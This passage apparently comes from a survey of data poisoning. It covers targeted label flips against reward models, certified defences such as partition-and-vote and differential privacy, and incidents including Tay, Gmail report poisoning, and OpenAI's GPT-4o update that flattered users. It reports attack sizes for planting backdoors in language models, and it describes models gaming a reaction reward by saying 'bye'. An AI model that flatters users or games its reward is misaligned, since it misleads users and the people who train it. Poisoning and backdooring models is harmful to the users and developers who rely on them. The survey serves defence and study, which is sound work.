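They first used the scores for an attack, flipping the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons. They then trained new reward models on the altered data and measured their accuracy on safety. Flipping 0.5% of the roughly 102,000 training comparisons, or about 510, reduced the safety accuracy of a reward model with 1 billion parameters from 92.3% to 83.1%. Flipping 5%, or about 5,100, reduced it to 71.8%. Random flips had almost no effect on safety accuracy, even at 5%. The targeted attack hardly changed the model's accuracy on ordinary chat.

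The same scores can help a defender. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores, accuracy on safety rose from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller reward model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in one with 3 billion parameters. Removing more than 4% did not help further, probably because it also removed useful borderline cases.

That test used ordinary data with natural mistakes and no planted poison. In principle, the method should work well against the flips that do the most damage. If a comparison scores 0.7, swapping its two answers changes the score to −0.7, making it one of the first a defender would remove. But the defender might have to learn the features from a reward model that the attacker has already poisoned, which could distort the scores. Features chosen for safety would also not catch ratings that promote an invented animal.

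## What can be guaranteed when the number of poisoned samples is bounded?

Certified defences can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned samples won't change a given prediction, but that number depends heavily on the task. With one method, the guarantee holds for half of the test images against up to nine added or deleted images in a dataset of 50,000 photographs, and up to 509 in a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. Most of these methods train many separate models, which reduces accuracy, increases computing time or does both. Guarantees are harder to give for online and active learning, because one poisoned sample can change which data the learner sees later.

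### What a certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that no attack using at most k poisoned samples can change the model's answer to a particular input. This includes attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas most of the defences in earlier sections have only been shown to work against the attacks that researchers tried. Krum, for example, seemed safe until Baruch and colleagues found harmful updates that it accepted.

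A certificate guarantees that the poison didn't change the model's answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's answer is correct and no attack of a given size could change it. This measure is conservative because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of k samples for each test input.

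### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by dividing the training data among many models. A fixed formula assigns each sample to one model using only the sample's own content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so a poisoned sample can't move any other sample to a different model. Each model trains separately with a fixed random seed and sample order, so the same data always produce the same model. The models then vote on each input's class, and the class with the most votes wins.

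Inserting or deleting one sample changes the training data of only one model, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 161 of 250 models classify a picture as a stop sign, 70 as a speed limit and 19 as something else. In the worst case, each poisoned sample switches a vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap of 91 by two. After 45 poisoned samples, "stop sign" still wins by 116 to 115, but a 46th could reverse the result. Altering an existing sample counts as deleting one and inserting another, which can affect two models, so the result is guaranteed for only up to 22 alterations.

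The operator doesn't need clean data to use this method. If models trained on possibly poisoned data vote 161 to 70, the result would have been the same without the poison, as long as the attacker inserted at most 45 samples. The guarantee also holds for inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, since the operator can count the votes on any input. But the operator can't tell from the votes whether the attacker stayed within the limit.

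The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
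| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |

The certified number can never exceed half the number of models, so a larger guarantee needs more models, each trained on less data. About 50 images per model are enough for digits, but 200 per model are too few for photographs, so the guarantee on CIFAR-10 shrinks when the number of models rises from 50 to 250. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in the Double-Cross experiments was 95% accurate. It used a different network, but the comparison suggests that protection against nine images lowers accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points.

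This trade-off may be hard to avoid. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as little data as possible.

Much larger guarantees are possible if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and the developer divides only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, this version covered 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, and the vote was 89.02% accurate. It suits a developer who trusts the images but not the annotators. It offers no guarantee against a clean-label attack, in which the attacker poisons the images instead of the labels.

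### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect the people whose data a model learns from. It adds random noise during training so that changing any one item in the training data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A smaller ε requires more noise and gives stronger privacy.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, show that this also limits poisoning. Changing k items one after another multiplies a probability by at most e^ε each time, or e^(k × ε) in total. Suppose the attacker wants to lower a cost that is never negative, such as the squared distance between the trained model and a model the attacker would prefer. Then:

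expected cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−k × ε) × expected cost without poisoning

If the attacker changes 10 items and ε is 0.1, the factor is e^(−1), so the cost can't fall below 37% of its original value. If ε is 1, the factor is e^(−10), or about 0.005%, which is too low to be a useful guarantee. To cut the cost to a tenth, the attacker must change at least 24 items when ε is 0.1, but might need to change only 3 when ε is 1. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset.

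Many private training methods meet a weaker condition that allows a small extra probability, δ, on top of the factor e^ε. Their guarantee disappears once the attacker changes enough items. For example, if the cost lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker changes 86 items.

The attacks Ma, Zhu and Hsu tested achieved less than the theorem allows. In a test with 317 data points and an ε of 0.1, changing 10 points did not reduce the cost much. The attacks grew stronger as they changed more points or raised ε. They don't know whether the theorem is too pessimistic or their attacks were too weak.

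Unlike partition and vote, differential privacy needs only one model. But its guarantee applies to an average over the random noise in training, so it doesn't certify any particular answer from the deployed model.

### Privacy per sample and per client

A guarantee that depends on the number of poisoned samples is of little use in federated learning, because one malicious client can poison as many of its own samples as it likes, as Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) point out in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*. If a client poisons 500 samples but otherwise trains as instructed, an ε of 0.1 per sample gives a factor of e^50. If the client instead sends an arbitrary update, the guarantee doesn't apply.

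The server can instead provide privacy per client, by limiting the size of each client's whole update and adding noise after combining the updates. In the formula, k is then the number of malicious clients. With an ε of 0.1, ten malicious clients can again lower the cost to 37% at best. But 100 of them, or 0.01% of the clients in a service with a million, could lower it to 0.005%.

In local differential privacy, each client adds the noise before sending anything, so that people don't have to trust the server. This can make poisoning easier, because malicious clients can skip both the clipping and the noise. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* also describes a protocol in which the noise gives attackers extra influence. If a parameter has to lie between c − r and c + r, each client reports one of two values:

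c ± r × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Honest clients choose between the two values at random, with probabilities that make the reports correct on average. When c is 0, r is 1 and ε is 0.1, the two values are about 20 and −20. An honest client whose parameter is 0.5 reports 20 about 51% of the time. A malicious client can report 20 every time, and the server can't reject the value because honest clients report it too.

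With a million clients, the noise from honest clients mostly cancels out, and the average is off by about 0.02. If 1% of the clients are malicious, they can shift the average by about 0.2. Without the noise, a server that enforced the range from −1 to 1 would limit that shift to about 0.01. When ε is 1, the reported values are only about 2.2 and −2.2, so weaker privacy gives attackers less influence.

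### Certificates for federated learning

Cao and colleagues adapt voting to limit the effect of malicious clients rather than poisoned samples. The server trains a separate federated model with each of many random groups of clients, then takes a vote over the models' predictions. In their main test, they divided MNIST digits among 1,000 clients and trained 500 models with 10 clients each.

If 20 of the clients are malicious, about 18% of all possible groups contain at least one of them. In the worst case, every model trained by one of these groups switches from the winning class to the runner-up. The certificate therefore holds if the winner leads by more than about 37 percentage points, plus a small margin because the server trains only a sample of the possible groups. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients and fell to zero with 61. When the clients held very different digits,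 it was 83% with 10 malicious clients. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with one malicious client.

In a smaller test with sensor data from 30 smartphone users, certified accuracy fell to zero with nine malicious users. *FLCert* (2022) also uses groups of clients, and proves that no method can certify robustness to more malicious clients from the same vote shares without assumptions about how the models learn.

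The method should be compatible with secure aggregation because it works with any way of combining updates, and the server needs only each group's total. But a total over 10 clients hides each person's contribution less well than a total over 1,000. Each client also has to help train five models on average, and the vote is less accurate than a single model when nobody attacks. A group of 10 phones may have too little data to train a useful keyboard model.

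*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains only one federated model. After each round, the server clips the combined model's parameters and adds noise to them. When training ends, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on each input. The certificate covers backdoors that change each poisoned sample by up to a certain amount. If all the malicious clients behave alike, doubling their number halves this amount, and so does doubling the factor by which they scale up their updates.

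This certificate depends on much stronger assumptions, including that all the malicious clients attack in the same round and train honestly in every other round. The loss also has to be convex, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum. Logistic regression, which Xie and colleagues used in their tests, meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't. More noise increased the certified size but lowered accuracy.

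### Certificates for stored reinforcement learning data

*COPA* (2022) extends certificates to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored records. It combines several policies and certifies the action they choose in each state. A single changed action can lead the agent into states it would not otherwise have reached, so *COPA* also provides a lower bound on the total reward.

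For example, suppose an attacker can change five votes. If the policies vote 30 to 10 for an action in the first state, the attacker cannot change the result. If they vote 18 to 14 in the next state, the attacker could reverse it. The defender then has to consider what follows each action. If one leads to a total reward of 8 and the other to 3, the guaranteed reward is 3.

These guarantees apply to a fixed dataset. They don't cover attacks such as SleeperNets, which change an agent's experience while it is still training.

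### Why online and active learning are harder

Partition and vote requires that a poisoned sample can't affect the data that other models receive. In active learning, one poisoned sample changes the model and therefore which samples are selected for labeling, so it could alter the rest of the training set. A developer could avoid this by running 50 separate learners, each with its own part of the pool, but a budget of 1,000 labels would then give each learner only 20.

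An online learner is easier to certify if the honest data don't depend on its answers. A service could assign each arriving item to one of 250 models by a fixed formula, and the certificate would hold even if the attacker watched the models and adapted. But many models influence their own future data. A spam filter affects which messages users see and report, and a recommender receives clicks only on items it shows. One changed answer could then alter the honest feedback that all 250 models receive. A stream also has no fixed end, so an attacker who adds one sample a day exceeds a limit of 45 in the seventh week.

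Narrower guarantees exist. As described earlier, some filters make certain attacks on online logistic regression impossible, and some bandit algorithms limit the loss in proportion to the tampering. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) also cites a 2025 paper by Bose and colleagues on certifying online learners against adaptive attackers, with applications to language models trained on human feedback.

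### Certificates for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. A certificate for the tenth token is therefore useless if an attacker could have changed the third. Ghitu and Wicker have all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. They certify a passage only up to the smallest attack size certified for any of its tokens.

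They also distinguish between changing an answer and forcing a particular harmful one. In the earlier vote of 161 to 70, 46 poisoned samples could be enough to change the winner. But if no model voted for the token the attacker wants, the attacker has to switch 81 of the 161 leading votes to that token to win 81 to 80. The vote therefore withstands up to 80 poisoned samples if only that token would do harm.

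The largest test used 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters. Each copy was fine-tuned on a separate share of 50,000 examples to choose the right software tool for a request, and the copies then voted. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change which tool the vote selected. The vote selected the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. These figures don't show how much dividing the data reduced accuracy.

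Answering took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 copies in parallel would remove the delay, but not the extra computation. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median number of examples to 163.

The guarantees were much weaker for preference data, which Ghitu and Wicker divided among only 20 models. On average, basic voting certified about the first six tokens of an answer with one poisoned comparison, but less than one token with nine. Specific harmful answers were harder to force. Even with nine poisoned comparisons, the certificates ruled out completing such an answer for about eight or nine tokens.

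### Certified limits and practical attacks

The table sets these guarantees beside the numbers from attacks described earlier. The models and goals differ, so the comparison is only rough.

| What the attacker controls | Certified limit | What an attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 9 images for half of the CIFAR-10 test set | About 50 images in an active learner's pool, for a backdoor that worked 44% of the time |
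| Federated clients | 20 of 1,000, with 88% certified accuracy | One client without clipping; about 5% of the clients in a round with clipping and noise |
| Fine-tuning examples | 248 of 50,000 for the median tool choice | 50 to 90 for a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Preference data | 9 comparisons, for less than one token on average | 100 to 200 ratings to promote a false statement |

Only the fine-tuning certificate clearly exceeds the number of poisoned samples that an attacker needed. The certificates are pessimistic, though, because they assume that one poisoned sample can corrupt a whole model. If it took 50 poisoned samples to corrupt each model, reversing a vote of 161 to 70 would require corrupting 46 models, or 46 × 50 = 2,300 poisoned samples.

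One experiment suggests that voting protects beyond its certified limit. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with an attack that was built around names such as Tesla and was not designed to defeat a vote. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, but a vote among 20 models reduced this to 5.7%. Each of the 20 was trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned comparisons, which may explain part of the improvement.

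Pretraining would be far harder to certify this way. To guarantee an answer against the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' attack, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Dividing that text among 501 models would leave each with about 520 million tokens, which at the same ratio is enough for a model with 26 million parameters.

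## Has it happened in deployed systems?

People have tried to poison deployed systems, but outsiders can seldom tell whether an attack changed what a model learned. None of the best-known cases clearly shows that a few samples were enough. At OpenAI and Meta, however, ordinary users' ratings noticeably changed how language models behaved, without any known attacker.

### Tay: learning or repetition

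Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Some praised Hitler. Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a coordinated attack.

MITRE, a US research organisation, lists Tay as a case of data poisoning in ATLAS, its public collection of attacks on AI systems. According to the entry, Tay used its conversations as training data, so it learned abusive language and later repeated it to people who had done nothing to prompt it.

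But users could also make Tay post abuse without teaching it anything. CNN (2016) reported that anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would tweet whatever they wrote. Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements, which can happen even if a model's parameters never change. Many people believed that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, but Microsoft's apology did not explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld noted at the time.

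Users made Tay, a deployed chatbot, publish abuse, but it is not clear how much of this came from changes to its training data. To find out, someone would need to check in Tay's logs whether users' phrases turned up later in unrelated conversations. If Tay did learn the abuse, it learned it from an organised crowd rather than from a few samples.

### False reports to Gmail

The attack on SpamBayes that Nelson and colleagues published in 2008 was still confined to the laboratory at the time. Mason (2008) wrote in an email to the SpamBayes mailing list, titled *interesting paper*, that he had not seen spammers use such attacks.

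Ten years later, Google was regularly seeing attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter. The attackers used false "not spam" reports instead of dictionary emails. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

This is good evidence that attackers target training data, because it comes from the company that received the reports. But Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts changed the filter. The attempts relied on large numbers of reports, perhaps because Google limits the influence of each one. He recommends capping how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. However, he says black-market forums routinely sell accounts, which weakens these limits. He also suggests running a new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and comparing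 their results before switching.

### Altered malware on VirusTotal

ATLAS also includes a 2020 case involving VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a suspicious file and see how different antivirus programs classify it. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023) repeats the ATLAS account and credits the security company McAfee with the discovery.

McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many versions of the same program within a short time. The versions had code that was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same compile time, which is when code is turned into a runnable file. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool called metame to produce the versions automatically.

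Some of the variants didn't run, but according to ATLAS, several antivirus companies still began to classify them as ransomware. The files and their labels therefore entered a source that companies use to train malware detectors. The published account doesn't identify a detector that trained on them or measure any resulting errors. It also doesn't establish who submitted the files or why. The AVID entry uses the same text, so it isn't independent confirmation.

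Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown in the laboratory how someone could exploit this route deliberately. They hid small malicious-looking patterns in harmless software so that antivirus programs would label it as malware. Those labels could then mislead detectors trained on them.

The cases in ATLAS come from real attacks or from realistic exercises by security teams, according to MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), so an entry is not always a real attack. Of the first 16 cases, only Tay and VirusTotal involve poisoned training data. A later entry came from the security company Trend Micro, which calls it a real-world data poisoning attack on an AI model hosted in the cloud. The company also reports finding 1,453 AI models in online registries, with weaknesses that attackers could exploit. An intruder who can reach a stored model may be able to change it without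 touching its training data, so "data poisoning" may not be the right name for every such attack.

### How ratings helped to make ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the 27th and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

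OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and training data. OpenAI believed that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not measure how much of the shift came from the ratings alone.

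OpenAI's checks before release partly relied on the same kind of signal. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A company that uses ratings both to train a model and to approve it could miss a poisoning attack in the same way if the attackers also rate the new model.

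OpenAI's account doesn't mention an attacker, and the ratings came from ChatGPT's ordinary users, so the episode is not evidence that a small number of false ratings could have the same effect.

### How Meta trains on "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn more heart-shaped "love" reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot give this reaction to about 0.1% of its messages, so the signal comes from a small part of the service's traffic. The share of users who react may differ, since one user can react many times.

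Han and colleagues used these reactions to train a reward model on a million examples. A random sample of a million messages would include only about 1,000 with a love reaction, so they raised the number to 100,000. If an attacker got 1,000 false love reactions into this dataset, they would make up 0.1% of all examples but 1% of those with a love reaction.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, using the love reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave the love reward a different weight in each version and tested all three on live users.

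| Weight of the love reward | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows an unintended effect. People often react with a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and the most strongly trained version sometimes did so in every turn.

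A rough calculation suggests that several hundred false reactions might create a preference for another rare word as strong as the one for "bye", if all of them entered the dataset. If "bye" was as common in the training data as in the first version's answers, it would have appeared in about 1,400 of the 100,000 messages with a reaction, instead of the 700 expected by chance. An attacker would probably need more false reactions than this suggests, because the reward model also learned to score warm and positive messages higher in general, and far more than 700 reactions supported that.

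Han and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback is occasionally adversarial. They tried to filter out reactions that taught the reward model to give proper refusals low scores, but the filter helped only slightly. They therefore kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. That reward might not stop an attack that promotes a product or a harmless-looking falsehood.

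The training method makes some attacks harder. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score. An attacker can therefore only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes, as in the laboratory attacks that used coin-flip prompts and votes.

### Volunteers' machines and phone keyboards

Some projects also accept completions from strangers' computers. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on completions from volunteers' machines. Each machine sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with its completions, and a trusted machine repeated the calculations to check that they matched.

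This kind of check should expose a completion that someone has edited or written with a different model, but it can't by itself detect a contributor who runs the right model many times and submits only the answers that suit them, as in the long-answer attack by Blagoev and colleagues.

Federated phone keyboards are vulnerable to anyone who can infect enough phones, especially if they want a backdoor triggered by a phrase that almost nobody types. If the service used secure aggregation, the operator would also struggle to identify afterwards which phones had sent the malicious updates.

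### What official bodies say

Official publications are more useful for describing poisoning than for judging how likely it is. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current taxonomy of attacks. According to the OECD's summary (2026), the taxonomy covers attackers' goals, abilities and knowledge as well as possible defences, and is meant to give future standards and guides a common language.

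According to SecurityWeek, NIST warned developers that no foolproof method existed for protecting AI systems, and encouraged researchers to look for better defences.

### Why so few cases are known

The small number of public cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* warns that flaws planted through training data may not be easy to detect, so an operator may never learn that a model has a backdoor.

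Operators also have little reason to publish what they find, because an announcement could embarrass the company and help other attackers. MITRE encourages organisations to share incidents, but it collects them in an anonymised dataset, so the public may not learn which system was attacked.

Even when a model clearly misbehaves, its developer may struggle to find the cause. OpenAI had full access to its data and training records, but could say only that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem. An attacker's ratings would add another possible cause.

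A lack of public cases is better evidence against very frequent attacks than against occasional ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that operators discover 5% of successful attacks and publish one in five of those. Each successful attack then has a 1% chance of becoming public. If 20 attacks had succeeded, there would be about an 82% chance that the public had heard of none. With 500, that chance would be below 1%.

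This evidence is also stronger for general damage than for backdoors. The public noticed Tay's abusive posts within hours, and OpenAI recognised the problem with its update within days.

### Why real attacks are harder than laboratory ones

Attacks may also be rare because they are difficult. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents in the training data. If a developer's filters and choice of sources kept only one web page in 20, an attacker would have to publish about 5,000 pages to get that many into the data.

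Publishing the same page 5,000 times wouldn't help if the developer removed duplicates, which is a common step in preparing web text. The attacker would need pages that differ enough to survive that step, and even varied copies can attract attention. On VirusTotal, the variants had different code but were noticed because they arrived suddenly and had identical compile times. The documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment ended in hundreds of random tokens, so a filter for low-quality text might also remove them. It would be less likely to remove documents that read like ordinary text.

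An outsider also doesn't know when the developer will collect the data or how much weight each source or reward will have. In Meta's experiment, the love reward was only one of three. If the dataset came from a billion messages, about a million would have had a love reaction, and Han and colleagues would have used only one in ten of those. An attacker would then need about 10,000 false reactions to get 1,000 into the training data.

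Many attackers have easier options than poisoning. Bursztein describes a spammer who discovered that if an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer filled an earlier, invisible copy with the names of reputable websites to mislead the filter. A spammer can test a trick like this by sending one email to their own account, but has to wait until the filter retrains to find out whether a poisoning attack has worked.
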